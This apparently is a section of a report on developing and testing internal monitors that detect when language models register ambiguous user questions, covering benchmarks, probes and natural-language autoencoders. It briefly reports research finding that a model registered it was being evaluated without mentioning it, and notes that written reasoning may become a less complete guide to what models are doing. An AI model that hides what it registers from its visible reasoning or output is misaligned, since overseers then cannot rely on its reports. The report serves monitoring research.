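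### What a monitor needs before anyone relies on it

A monitor for ambiguity should outperform a classifier that uses only the input's length or words. One way to build a fairer test is to take inputs from a single source and have people sort them, as Riedler and colleagues did when they relabelled ClearVQA questions. The monitor should also outperform a well-designed prompt that asks the model whether the input is ambiguous, since a prompt takes much less work to set up.

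A monitor's developers need separate results for missing details, unclear references, ambiguous words and ambiguous sentence structures. An overall score can hide a serious gap, as it would for a detector like Chen and colleagues' that misses mainly unclear references. Developers also need to test the monitor on hard questions with only one reading. If it flags those, it is detecting uncertainty in general, and the system will ask users to clarify questions that are already clear.

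The tests should use inputs from ordinary conversations, in realistic proportions and with the usual accompanying documents and earlier messages. A long passage can change a detector's performance, as it apparently did on AmbigQA. A probe depends on a particular model's hidden states, so its developers should retest it whenever they update that model. They should also check that acting on the flags helps users. On AQuA, the probe was usually right, but the models still often failed to respond properly.

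Some proposed signals would need further work to pass such tests. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) tracks the gain and loss of usable information between a model's layers, which requires no additional training, and applies this to prompts that are ambiguous or lack information. But the method is meant to detect unreliable answers, which a model can also give to clear questions.

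Interest in monitoring models from the inside has grown for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers expect a model's written reasoning to become a less complete guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "the user didn't say which team" will catch fewer of the ambiguities it registers.

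Lindsey writes that concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effects and limits.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. Using the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. They checked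 these findings with other methods.

That resembles the gap between registering an ambiguity and reporting it. The tool could improve on a probe because it doesn't need examples labelled "ambiguous" and "clear", and it might identify which detail is missing. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible one could be wrong. A first test could use the championship question and check whether the descriptions mention the missing team when the user hasn't named one, and stop mentioning it when the user has.
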